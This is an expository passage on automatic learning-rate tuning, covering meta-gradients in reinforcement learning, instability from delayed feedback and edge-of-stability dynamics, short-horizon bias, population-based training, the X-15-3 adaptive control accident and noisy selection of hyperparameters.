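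The team started every run with a learning rate 10 to 100 times below the good range. On CIFAR-10, all the combinations they tried beat the best fixed rate for the same optimiser, and MetaOptimize also did well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When they trained a language model with 15 million parameters on simple children's stories, MetaOptimize outperformed the fixed rates and four other automatic methods, but it did not beat a well-tuned cosine schedule within 30,000 steps. It increased the time per step by 44% on ImageNet and 13% on the stories. On ImageNet, separate rates for different parts of the network were no better than a single rate. These tasks all used fixed data, so they don't test the method in changing environments, which is where the team mainly intends it to be used.

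### Meta-gradients in reinforcement learning

The same calculation can tune other settings. In Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, an agent updates its parameters on one stretch of experience and then measures how well the new parameters do on the next. If $\psi$ is any setting that affects the update smoothly and $J$ is the measured loss, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\psi} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta_{\text{new}}} \cdot \frac{d\theta_{\text{new}}}{d\psi}$$

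If $\psi$ is the learning rate, this again becomes the product of successive gradients. The team instead tuned the discount factor $\gamma$ and the setting $\lambda$, which here determines how much the agent relies on its own predictions when it estimates the return. The learning rate started at 0.0006 and fell linearly to zero. The results therefore support tuning the return by gradient descent but don't directly test tuning the learning rate.

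The table gives median scores over 57 Atari games as a percentage of human performance, for episodes that began at positions from human play.

| Settings tuned by gradient | Discount of 0.99 | Discount of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144% | 212% |
| $\lambda$ | 157% | 214% |
| $\gamma$ | 233% | 268% |
| Both | 222% | 293% |

In the last two rows, which tune the discount, the column heading refers to the fixed discount in the outer loop's measure of performance. The gains are large, but raising the discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the score almost as much as the gradient method did afterwards. With the games' ordinary starting positions and a discount of 0.995, tuning both settings raised the score from 257% to 288%, while tuning $\lambda$ alone lowered it slightly.

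Tuning the return also changes what the agent is trying to learn. When the discount changed, the agent's predictions still reflected the old one. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent's network the current settings as an extra input. Without that input, the score with a tuned discount fell from 268% to 183%, lower than with no tuning. The fixed discount in the outer loop's measure also matters, because an outer loop that could change its own measure could improve the measured result without improving play. The outer rate was 0.001 here as well, but the team chose it by a search on six of the 57 games.

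Tuning the update itself is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) studies trained optimisers, which learn a whole update rule instead of just a rate. One, VeLO, took 4,000 processor-months to train and works on many standard tasks without tuning, yet it does poorly in reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues blame the noise in the agent's gradients, which makes the outer gradient noisy too. A poor optimiser then produces a poor policy, which collects poor data, from which the optimiser learns little. A lower outer-loop loss also does not reliably mean a higher return.

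Part of the remedy was to train many agents at once and restart them at staggered times, so that the optimiser always received gradients from early, middle and late training. With staggered restarts and a simpler design, an optimiser trained only on toy tasks also worked on simulated robots.

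## How the feedback loop becomes unstable

A learner and the rule that sets its learning rate form a single dynamical system. The current parameters and rate determine the next loss, which determines the next rate. A rule that looks sensible on its own can therefore drive the rate far too high or far too low, especially if loss measurements arrive late or if the learner's progress changes which rates are stable.

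### Late scores

Take the parabola with curvature 1, where the error grows at any rate above 2. Suppose a rule raises the rate by 10% after each fall in loss and halves it after each rise:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t)\,x_t, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1.1\,\eta_t & \text{if the loss fell} \\ 0.5\,\eta_t & \text{if it rose} \end{cases}$$

The rate starts at 0.5 and, after eight increases, passes 1, the best rate for this parabola. The loss is still falling, so the rule keeps raising the rate. After 15 increases the rate is 2.09, and the next update makes the error 9% larger. The rule then halves the rate to 1.04 and starts raising it again. The rate keeps swinging between about 1 and 2, with a cut roughly every eight steps, but this does no harm. The error shrinks more than 4,000-fold in the first full cycle because the rate spends much of it close to 1.

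Now suppose each score arrives ten steps late. When the rate passes 2, the rule is still responding to falls in loss from earlier steps, so it raises the rate ten more times, to 5.42. At that rate, an update multiplies the size of the error by 4.4. The first cut only brings the rate down to 2.71, which is still too high. Two halvings would be enough, but the rule halves the rate twelve times because twelve updates in a row increased the loss. The rate ends up at 0.0013 and needs 77 increases to pass 2 again.

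| Increase per step | Delay | Highest rate | Growth of the error while the rate is above 2 | Lowest rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.09 | 1.09 times | 1.04 |
| 10% | 5 steps | 3.36 | 19 times | 0.053 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 5.42 | 16,000 times | 0.0013 |
| 2% | 10 steps | 2.49 | 11 times | 0.0012 |

The gain of a loop is how strongly it reacts to a score. A rule that raises the rate by a fraction $g$ per step multiplies the rate by $(1+g)^d$ during a delay of $d$ steps. For a ten-step delay, that factor is 2.59 with 10% increases and 1.22 with 2% increases. The loop can therefore tolerate a long delay or a high gain if the other is small. However, a low gain makes the rate rise slowly, and the 2% rule needs 71 increases to reach the limit for the first time. Because the 2% rule still halves the rate after every bad score, the rate falls just as low as under the 10% rule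 and then needs about 375 increases to recover.

A rate that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. At 0.0013 the learner wastes time but keeps what it has learned, whereas one update at 5.42 undoes about two updates at 0.5. In this example the error had shrunk to about three billionths before the rate passed 2, so it stayed small even after growing 16,000-fold. Noise normally keeps the error from getting that small. An error of 0.01 would have grown to about 160, and a neural network might never recover from such a rise.

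Some delay is hard to avoid when performance sets the learning rate. An agent's return is complete only when the episode ends, and a validation score takes time to compute. Averaging the last 20 scores to reduce noise adds more delay, because those scores are about ten measurements old on average. Using a signal that changes sooner can help more than measuring faster. On this parabola, the product of successive gradients turns negative as soon as the rate exceeds 1, seven increases before the loss first rises.

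### Sharpness that responds to the rate

A rule that had no delay and never let the learning rate exceed the stability limit would work on a parabola. On neural networks, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) found in *Stepping on the Edge* that such a rule can slow training almost to a halt, because the network's sharpness depends on the rates the learner has been using.

Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch training, where every update uses the whole data set, at a constant learning rate $\eta$. They found that the sharpness rises during training, which they call progressive sharpening, until it reaches about $2/\eta$, or near 200 at a rate of 0.01. It then hovers there for a long time, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. It is surprising because on a parabola with the same curvature, training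 would make no further progress in the steepest direction, and would diverge if the sharpness rose any further.

Roulet and colleagues compared constant rates with two classical tuners that choose a new rate for every update. A line search tries a rate, checks whether the loss falls by enough, and shrinks the rate until it does. A greedy tuner fits a parabola to the loss along the planned direction $u$ and goes to the bottom of it:

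$$\eta = \frac{-\nabla L \cdot u}{u^{\top} H u}$$

The numerator is how steeply the loss falls in that direction, and the denominator is the loss's curvature in the same direction, calculated from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Both tuners worked well on simple linear problems. On neural networks trained with full batches, they lowered the loss more in a single step than a constant rate did, but fell behind a tuned constant rate in the long run. Neither tuner has a rule for reducing the rate over time, yet the rate dropped by three orders of magnitude. The sharpness rose at the same time, and the product of rate and sharpness stayed just below the limit of 2. The gradient grew less than tenfold, far too little to make up for the drop in the rate.

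To explain this, the team used a model by Alex Damian and colleagues. It follows the position $x$ of the parameters along the steepest direction, measured from the bottom of the valley, and the sharpness $\lambda$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta_t\,(a - b\,x_t^2)$$

The equation for $x$ is the same as for the parabola, except that the curvature now changes. In the equation for $\lambda$, $a$ measures how quickly ordinary progress in reducing the loss increases the sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects this growth to feature learning, the changes in a network's internal representations as it trains. The number $b$ measures how strongly a large swing across the valley pushes the parameters toward flatter regions.

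With a constant rate of 0.1 and $a = b = 1$, the limit is a sharpness of 20. While $x$ is near zero, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step. Once the sharpness passes 20, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When $x^2$ exceeds 1, the sharpness begins to fall, by 0.8 per step at $x = 3$. It soon drops below 20, the swings in $x$ shrink, and the cycle begins again. The instability therefore corrects itself, provided that the swings can grow large enough to lower the sharpness.

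The tuners don't give it room. Roulet and colleagues represent them by a rule that keeps the rate slightly below the limit, such as $\eta_t = 1.9/\lambda_t$. The factor $1 - \eta_t\lambda_t$ is then always −0.9, so $x$ shrinks toward zero and the term $b\,x_t^2$ disappears. What remains is

$$\lambda_{t+1} \approx \lambda_t + \frac{1.9\,a}{\lambda_t}$$

Squaring both sides shows that $\lambda^2$ grows by about $3.8a$ at every step, without limit. If $a = 1$ and the sharpness starts at 10, it reaches about 195 after 10,000 steps, and the rate falls from 0.19 to about 0.01. The rule lowers the rate as the sharpness rises, and the lower rate removes the only effect that would have reduced the sharpness. Neither delay nor noise causes this growth, since the measurements are accurate and on time.

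### Tuning to the edge

Roulet and colleagues propose a tuner called Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning, or CDAT, which multiplies the greedy rate by a constant:

$$\eta = \sigma\,\frac{\max(-\nabla L \cdot u,\ 0)}{|u^{\top} H u|}$$

Setting $\sigma = 1$ gives the greedy tuner, and $\sigma = 2$ gives the highest rate at which the fitted parabola does not predict a rise in loss. On a real parabola with one parameter, $\sigma = 2$ would be a bad choice because it puts the rate exactly at the stability limit. On neural networks trained with full batches, $\sigma = 2$ generally matched or beat a tuned constant rate and always beat $\sigma = 1$. A value of 2.0625, slightly past the limit, did even better in all but one comparison, while 2.5 usually led to divergence.

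The rate under CDAT rose early in training, much as it does in the warm-up phase that engineers build into schedules, and the sharpness stayed level or fell slightly. This fits the explanation, since a rate that can temporarily exceed the limit lets the swings across the valley grow and flatten the loss. The two-equation model is too simple to predict which values of $\sigma$ will work, however. It predicts runaway sharpening below 2 and divergence above 2, but a small range around 2 worked in practice. The team attributes the difference to effects that the model omits.

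A bigger limitation is that most of these results come from full-batch training, while large networks are normally trained on small batches. Noise weakens progressive sharpening, and a curvature estimate from one batch can be wrong for the whole data set. With smaller batches, the best value of $\sigma$ was lower and CDAT lost much of its advantage. At some batch sizes, the greedy tuner did better than the one at the edge of stability. This is consistent with earlier work in which line searches performed well on small batches.

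*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle and if the learning rate allows the increase. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) introduces a measure that takes less computation and reports progressive sharpening in language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They trained models with up to 787 million parameters using AdamW and ordinary batches. At many points in training, they replaced the real loss with a local parabola and simulated training at slightly different learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Most of the points they checked were close to the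 threshold between stability and divergence. Training was no longer near that threshold once the schedule had lowered the rate enough, or if the batch was too small.

Cai and colleagues also had to correct for directions in which the loss curves downward. In those directions, training on a parabola would diverge at every positive learning rate, although the real training remains stable. A tuner that treats the parabola's limit on the rate as absolute can therefore be wrong in a way that lowering the rate can't fix.

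Other results count against reacting to every rise in loss. R and Frochte (2026), in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, saw the same combination of rising sharpness and falling rates when they trained an image classifier with a line search. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026), models with 22 million and 130 million parameters continued from the same checkpoint at half, the same or double the learning rate of the Muon optimiser. At first, the Muon update at the doubled rate would have raised the loss on its own. The curvature then moved back toward its earlier value, and in both models the doubled rate ended with a lower validation loss than the others. A rule that halved the rate after the first bad step would have cancelled an increase that later proved beneficial.

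### Policies that change their own data

So far the loss has depended only on the parameters. In reinforcement learning, each new policy also changes the data, so a change in the score can come from the last learning rate, the new data, or both.

Suppose a game-playing agent reaches a level it has never seen. Its predictions are poor there, so its loss jumps. A rule that halves the learning rate after a rise in loss would slow learning just when the agent has most to learn. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) proposes a controller that instead raises the rate when error rises, on the assumption that the data have changed and the learner needs to adapt, and lowers it again as the error declines. This works if the data have changed, but if too high a rate caused the error, the controller would add to the instability.

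The loop can also go wrong while the loss is improving. For example, an agent may drift into a policy of standing still in a corner. It then collects almost identical data, which are easy to predict, so its loss falls and the rule raises the learning rate. But the agent gathers no experience that could help it find a better policy.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) demonstrates a related problem with neural networks that control a simulated mechanical system. A network trained in advance fitted its initial data best but could not keep the system on its intended path, because its own actions changed the conditions under which it had to work. Networks that continued to learn lagged behind the moving target if their learning rate was too low. If the rate was too high, they changed about as fast as the system they were controlling, and the system began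 to chatter.

A score can stay steady while the policies behind it keep changing. In matching pennies, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, even while their policies circle the equilibrium. *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence* (Abdallah, 2009) describes a less obvious case, with 100 simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Tasks arrived at the agents in the centre, and each agent could carry out a task or pass it to a neighbour. The global score was the average time from a task's arrival to its completion. Messages took time to travel, so agents learned the results of their choices late.

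Abdallah compared the Weighted Policy Learner with Bowling's later version of Win or Learn Fast. Over 200,000 time steps, both seemed to converge, the latter after about 75,000 steps. Abdallah then measured the entropy of each agent's policy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2 \pi(a)$$

An agent that chooses equally among four options has an entropy of 2 bits. One that picks a single option 97% of the time and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. With Bowling's algorithm, the average entropy was still falling at step 200,000, although the score looked flat. Abdallah repeated the simulation for 600,000 steps, and completion times began to worsen after about 250,000. With the Weighted Policy Learner, both the score and the entropy stayed steady.

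An outer loop that checked only the global score would have received no signal to change the learning rate for some 175,000 steps before the decline. The study covers a single simulated case, though, and Abdallah did not establish what caused the decline. Entropy can also miss policy changes. If an agent switches from choosing one neighbour 90% of the time to choosing another 90% of the time, its policy changes greatly but its entropy stays the same. The KL divergence between the earlier and later policies would detect that switch.

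### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, had a control system that adjusted its own gain, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded when the aircraft was not rotating as commanded. The system raised the gain until oscillations appeared, then lowered it. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how large commands could mask the oscillations, letting the gain rise too far.

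On 15 November 1967, the X-15 entered a spin and later broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. An 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the control system's oscillation, but not Adams's recovery from the spin. The researchers concluded that the adaptive gains could not compensate for such a sudden change.

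Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also weigh the electrical and instrument failures and their effect on the decisions of the pilot, Adams. In their slides, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, they trace the electrical disturbance to arcing in experimental equipment that had not undergone environmental testing. Ground controllers kept reassuring Adams despite signs of trouble, and he appears to have misread a two-mode display. The researchers still conclude that oscillations induced by the control system destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the system would probably have prevented them.

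The comparison with learning rates is limited because the aircraft's gain scaled an immediate physical response, while a learning rate scales lasting changes to parameters. Engineers can also stop a training run and restore an earlier copy of the model.

### Limits on the rate

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use a PID controller to set the learning rate from the training loss. This standard type of controller responds to an error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. According to the survey, researchers have so far used only fairly simple control techniques. The simplest protection is to keep the learning rate between a minimum and a maximum.

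If a schedule satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions, it still satisfies them after a controller multiplies each scheduled rate by a number between 0.5 and 2. The sum of the rates is still infinite, because halving every term does not make it finite. The sum of their squares is at most four times as large, so it is still finite. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) uses an argument of this kind to show that its controller preserves convergence, however poor its individual decisions are. The argument holds only if the multiplier stays within fixed limits and the controller chooses it before drawing the next batch.

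Such a guarantee applies to long-run performance, so performance can still be poor for a time. R and Frochte aim to prevent sudden divergence instead. They run a short line search before training to estimate how large a step they can take without destabilizing the loss, then cap Adam's learning rate accordingly. On an image-classification task, Adam alone diverged at rates of 0.1 and above. With an early version of the cap, accuracy stayed between 79% and 83% for chosen rates from 0.001 to 3.0, and the line search added only about 1% to the computation needed for training.

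One measurement at the start was not enough for GPT-2, a small language model, because its curvature rose substantially within five updates. The recommended version therefore repeats the check nine times over the first 50 updates and lowers the cap if necessary. It prevented divergence in all the GPT-2 runs. In a separate test on nine architectures, it failed in two of 54 runs, both at a rate 100 times too high. The cap also does not guarantee good learning, since in a text-classification test at an aggressive rate, the capped run did not diverge but was no more accurate than guessing. R and Frochte also tried controllers that adjusted the rate throughout training, but these did not transfer well to other tasks and sometimes did harm.

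A floor protects against the opposite failure. In the delayed example, a floor of 0.1 would reduce the recovery from 77 increases to 32. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) includes a floor in a controller that lowers the rate during sensitive periods of language-model training:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta \cdot \max\left(c_{\min},\ \frac{1}{1 + \gamma a}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the amount by which a sensitivity score exceeds a threshold, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. With $\gamma = 1$ and $a = 3$, the controller would cut the rate to a quarter, but a floor of $c_{\min} = 0.5$ would limit the cut to half. The scores come from an earlier baseline run, so the controller acts like a schedule, and its own effects cannot make it oscillate. Because a steadier run is not necessarily better, its designers judge the controller by the trade-off between stability and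 validation loss.

### Slower loops and uneven changes

The delayed example becomes much more stable if the rule holds each rate until the first score from that rate has arrived. The rate then never exceeds 2.09, and the error grows by a factor of 2.5 while the rule waits, instead of 16,000. But the rate takes 165 steps to reach the limit, compared with 15 before.

*LionVote* (2026) takes a similar approach with neural networks. It changes the rate for each layer by a factor of about 1.57 and then leaves several passes through the data before the next change, so that the sharpness has time to adjust. Its designers acknowledge that theory does not single out this factor. *IGT-OMD* (2026) instead lowers the rate according to how much feedback is outstanding:

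$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt{1 + \beta\,\sigma_t}}$$

where $\sigma_t$ measures the outstanding feedback and $\beta$ determines how cautious the learner is. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_t = 8$, the rate is a third of its usual value. It returns to normal when nothing is outstanding.

A slow feedback loop cannot respond in time to a failure that develops within a few updates, so it also needs a faster safeguard, such as gradient clipping or an overshoot bound that limits each update.

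Because high rates do more damage than low ones, a rule might raise the rate by 10% when the loss falls and halve it when the loss rises. One halving cancels about seven increases, so the rate tends to fall if noise alone makes the loss rise on more than 12% of steps. If noise makes it rise on half of them, the rate typically falls a thousandfold in 23 steps. Lowering the rate does not stop these false alarms if they come from differences between batches, so the rule can keep cutting until learning stops. A partial remedy is to cut only when the loss exceeds its recent average by a clear margin. Length-triggered decay avoids repeated false alarms by using its warning sign only once, but it cannot raise the rate again after an unnecessary cut.

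### Returning to a saved state

Lowering the rate prevents further damage, but restoring an earlier copy of the parameters can undo past damage. A line search does this on a small scale by discarding each trial step that fails and trying a shorter one. But because it tests every update, it suppresses the temporary rises in loss that keep sharpness under control. SOLAR's circuit breaker is better in this respect because it ignores small rises.

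The saved copy has to come from before the damage began. With a ten-step delay, the learner has already made 11 updates above the limit when the first bad score arrives, so a copy from five steps ago would be damaged too. The system also has to change whatever caused the failure, because if it restores the old parameters and continues at the same rate, the run is likely to fail again in much the same way.

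Restoring the parameters may not be enough for an agent that stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. If the failed policy filled the store with thousands of useless episodes, the restored agent will learn from them unless the system removes them or also restores an earlier copy of the store.

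## How short-term and noisy scores select the wrong learning rate

An outer loop can be stable, receive every measurement on time and still settle on a bad learning rate. It raises the score it was given, but that score may be measured before the rate's main effects appear, or it may be partly luck. Both problems are common. A better search doesn't remove them, and a more thorough one can make them worse.

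### Quick gains in steep directions

In this example, the loss has two directions. The steep one has curvature 1 and gradient noise of variance 1. The shallow one has curvature 0.01 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no noise. The learner has trained at a rate of 0.5 for some time. Noise keeps the expected loss in the steep direction at 0.167, and the shallow direction still has an error of 10, which adds a loss of 0.5. The outer loop can keep the rate at 0.5 or cut it to 0.05. The table gives the expected total loss for each choice.

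| Steps from now | Keep 0.5 | Cut to 0.05 now | Keep 0.5 until step 450, then cut to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.662 | 0.651 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.563 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.465 | 0.350 |
| 500 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.019 |

An immediate cut reduces the noise in the steep direction within a few dozen steps, so it gives the lower loss for the first 42 steps. But it also slows the shallow direction, from removing 0.5% of the error per step to 0.05%, and the effect on the loss builds up slowly. The best of the three plans makes the same cut near the end, when little error remains to be removed in the shallow direction, and its final loss is about 17 times lower than with the immediate cut.

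A tuner that picks the best rate for only the next step does even worse. It would choose 0.26 now and a lower rate each time after that, reaching about 0.02 within 200 steps. After 500 steps, its loss would be about 0.40.

Wu, Ren and colleagues named this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). They studied a quadratic with 1,000 directions of very different curvature and compared three ways of setting the learning rate and the momentum (the share of the previous update carried into the next). A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for settings chosen greedily, one step at a time. The optimised schedule made almost no early progress in the steepest directions. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps while the shallow directions improved, then lowered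 it.

### When one step of lookahead is enough

In some cases the greedy choice is also the best long-run choice. With a single direction and no momentum, the best rate at every step is

$$\eta^* = \frac{A}{h\,(A + \sigma^2)}$$

where $A$ is the expected squared error, $h$ is the curvature, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, expressed as a random shift in the position of the minimum. Substituting this rate into the update gives the next squared error:

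$$\frac{1}{A_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

A smaller error now always leads to a smaller error later, so accepting a larger error in the meantime has no benefit. If $h$, $\sigma^2$ and the initial $A$ all equal 1, the best rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, much like the classical $1/t$ schedule.

The same holds with many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise. It also holds for any quadratic without noise if the tuner chooses both the learning rate and momentum greedily. The method is then equivalent to conjugate gradient, which at each step reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise from their 1,000-direction problem, the greedy and optimised schedules matched.

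The bias therefore occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature, and ordinary neural-network training has plenty of both. Larger batches reduce the noise, and some optimisers rescale the parameters to even out the curvature. Wu and colleagues suggest that greedy tuning might work well if these remedies were effective enough, but they did not test this.

### The bias in neural networks

In their first neural-network experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits again and again, adjusting a decay schedule by gradient descent after each run. The schedule was

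$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

and the tuner chose the initial rate $\eta_0$ and the exponent $\beta$. The score was the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The chosen exponent differed by more than two orders of magnitude between the shortest and the longest horizon. It isn't hard to see why such exponents fail later. To halve the rate within 100 steps, $\beta$ has to be 35, and by step 20,000 a schedule with that exponent would have divided the rate by about $10^{24}$.

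When the team ran all the chosen schedules for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the one tuned for 20,000. Classification error differed less, though the network trained with the 100-step schedule was clearly undertrained.

A second experiment adjusted the rate and momentum during training, looking only five steps ahead. On the digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate soon fell to very low values from every starting point, and training slowed sharply. A hand-tuned fixed rate did much better. To remove the noise from the lookahead, the team then used the same batch for all five steps. The rates instead became so high that training was unstable, because a step that suits one batch perfectly is too large for the others.

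Both experiments deliberately gave the tuners far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure had to come from the score and not from a poor search. In early trials, weaker tuners had sometimes got stuck at learning rates that happened to work well. A good result from a short-horizon tuner may therefore mean only that the tuner optimizes its score poorly, in which case improving it would make training worse.

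The direct remedy is to count later losses, but this takes a lot of compute. Each update of the decay schedule took a complete run, and the team planned 5,000 updates. At a horizon of 20,000 steps, tuning two numbers for a small network would take 100 million training steps.

MetaOptimize avoids the repeated runs, but discounting can bring some of the bias back. In the full calculation by Sharifnassab and colleagues, the recorded effect of past rates is multiplied by $\gamma(1 - \eta h)$ at each step in a direction with curvature $h$. In the two-direction example, at a rate of 0.5 and with no discounting, the effect halves at every step in the steep direction but takes 138 steps to halve in the shallow one. A discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ shortens that to 46 steps, so the tuner would undervalue the progress that a high rate makes in the shallow direction.

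### Greedy selection in populations

Population-based training has the same weakness, because it decides which copies to keep from their scores partway through the run. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed this on ImageNet with 50 networks and selection every 2,400 steps. A good hand-tuned schedule for this task keeps the learning rate high for 30 passes through the data before first lowering it. In the population, a network following this schedule would have to survive about 15 rounds of selection against networks that had already lowered their rates and scored better as a result. Networks that kept their rates high did not survive, and the population's learning rate fell almost from the start.

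The team then trained new networks from scratch with the best survivor's learning rates. These networks reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. This result shows that the survivor's schedule itself was poor and rules out bad luck in the surviving parameters as the main cause.

To counter short-term selection, FIRE PBT splits the population into groups that form a chain. The last group selects on current accuracy, as usual. Each of the others selects on how fast a network improves once it switches to the settings of the next group in the chain. To measure this, extra workers called evaluators copy a network's parameters, train them with those settings and record the accuracy curve. Two curves are compared only where their accuracy is similar, since a network that starts lower has more room to improve. The assumption is that, of two networks with similar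 accuracy and similar settings, the one that improves faster will finish higher. FIRE PBT found schedules that reached 76.5% accuracy, matching hand tuning. One experiment used about 200 processor-core-days, 50 times as much as a single training run.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, studied a simpler setting, the time between rounds of selection. They trained 32 agents at a time to control simulated robots, tuning the learning rate and a bonus for random exploration. They compared the results with random search, which trained 32 agents with random fixed settings, copied nothing between them, and reported the best agent. After 50 million steps, standard population-based training with selection every million steps matched or beat random search on most tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five tasks.

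| Score after a billion steps | Random search | Selection every million steps | Several time scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D the standard population had already scored 3,822 at 50 million steps, so the next 950 million steps gained it almost nothing.

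Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways for a population to collapse. In one, copies with lower learning rates refine the behaviour the population has already found and beat the copies that are still exploring. On the Humanoid task, for example, some agents learn to run on one leg, and changing that gait lowers their reward a lot before it raises it. In the other, repeated copying makes the agents so similar that the population is in effect searching from a single point. To separate the two, the team fixed every setting at its default and copied only parameters. The standard method still did worse than agents trained without copying on some tasks, so loss of diversity can do harm on its own. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying alone helped, but performance fell when the team switched tuning back on.

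Slower selection helped, and waiting 10, 25 or 50 million steps between rounds mostly beat random search. But the best interval was 25 million steps on HalfCheetah and 50 million on Humanoid, and nobody would know that in advance. The team's own method therefore runs four groups of eight agents, each group with its own interval. An agent that scores worse than one in a slower group can copy that agent's parameters and settings. An agent in a slow group can copy parameters from a faster one but never its settings, which keeps greedily lowered learning rates out of the slow groups. This version had the highest score on all five tasks.

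Part of the gain came from copying agents that had been lucky in training, not from tuning. The four-group method still improved results considerably when every setting was fixed. Doulazmi and colleagues say the field needs a better account of where the benefits of populations come from. Theory is at an early stage. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes population training with continuous equations for very large populations. It leaves the effects of finite size to later work, although luck matters most in small populations.

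### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an outer loop tries 20 equally good learning rates and scores each once, with random error of standard deviation $s$. The highest score is on average $1.87s$ above the true value. If every rate gives 70% accuracy and $s$ is 2 points, the winner will appear to give 73.7% on average. With five rates the excess is $1.16s$, and with 100 it is $2.51s$, so trying more rates makes the winning score less trustworthy.

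The choice itself does no harm here, since any of the 20 rates would do. Usually, though, the rates differ somewhat in true value. If those true values have the same standard deviation as the error, half of the winner's apparent lead is real on average. Picking the top score is then still the best use of the data, but the designers should expect the lead to shrink by half when they measure again.

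The tuner chooses worse learning rates when some rates give noisier results than others. Suppose 10 cautious rates have a true accuracy of 70%, measured with a standard error of 1 point, and 10 aggressive rates have a true accuracy of 68%, with a standard error of 4 points. The best score will average 71.5% among the cautious rates and 74.2% among the aggressive ones, so the tuner will usually pick an aggressive rate and lose 2 points of accuracy.

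Scoring each learning rate four times and averaging the results halves the standard error, and also halves the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance. If only the final estimate matters, it takes less compute to score just the winner again and discard the score used to select it.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) faced this noise in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, where they trained groups of eight language models by reinforcement learning. One of their validation sets had 229 puzzles, each answered twice. For a model that solves 75% of them, random variation in its answers alone can shift the score by about 2 points. Copying a model's parameters on such evidence would often replace a good learner with one that scored higher by chance. The system therefore considers changes only for models in the bottom quarter. If one of these trails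 the best model by more than a set margin, it keeps its parameters but gets new settings. It copies another model's parameters only if it trails by more than a second, larger margin.

The models also train at different speeds, because settings such as the batch size change how long an update takes. Comparing their latest scores would favour whichever model had trained longest, so Xu and colleagues compare scores at equal running time.

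The group of eight did better on average than eight separate runs on all four benchmarks, measured on test data not used for selection.

| Test accuracy on puzzles | Average of 8, good initial settings | Best on validation, good initial settings | Average of 8, poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

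When the initial settings were well tuned, changing them during training gave no benefit beyond copying, and the best model was no better than the best of eight separate runs. When the settings were poor, including a learning rate that was too high, copying prevented most of the damage and changing the settings undid much of the rest. The learning rate rose early and fell later, so this population avoided the early decay seen on ImageNet. The team did not test whether the margins were the reason.

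### How a validation set wears out

Scoring a model repeatedly on the same validation set averages out the randomness in its answers, but the set will still contain some questions that happen to favour one model over another. The first model scored on the set has not adapted to these quirks, but later models may have if earlier scores influenced their training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive reuse and gives the tuning of training settings as a prominent example.

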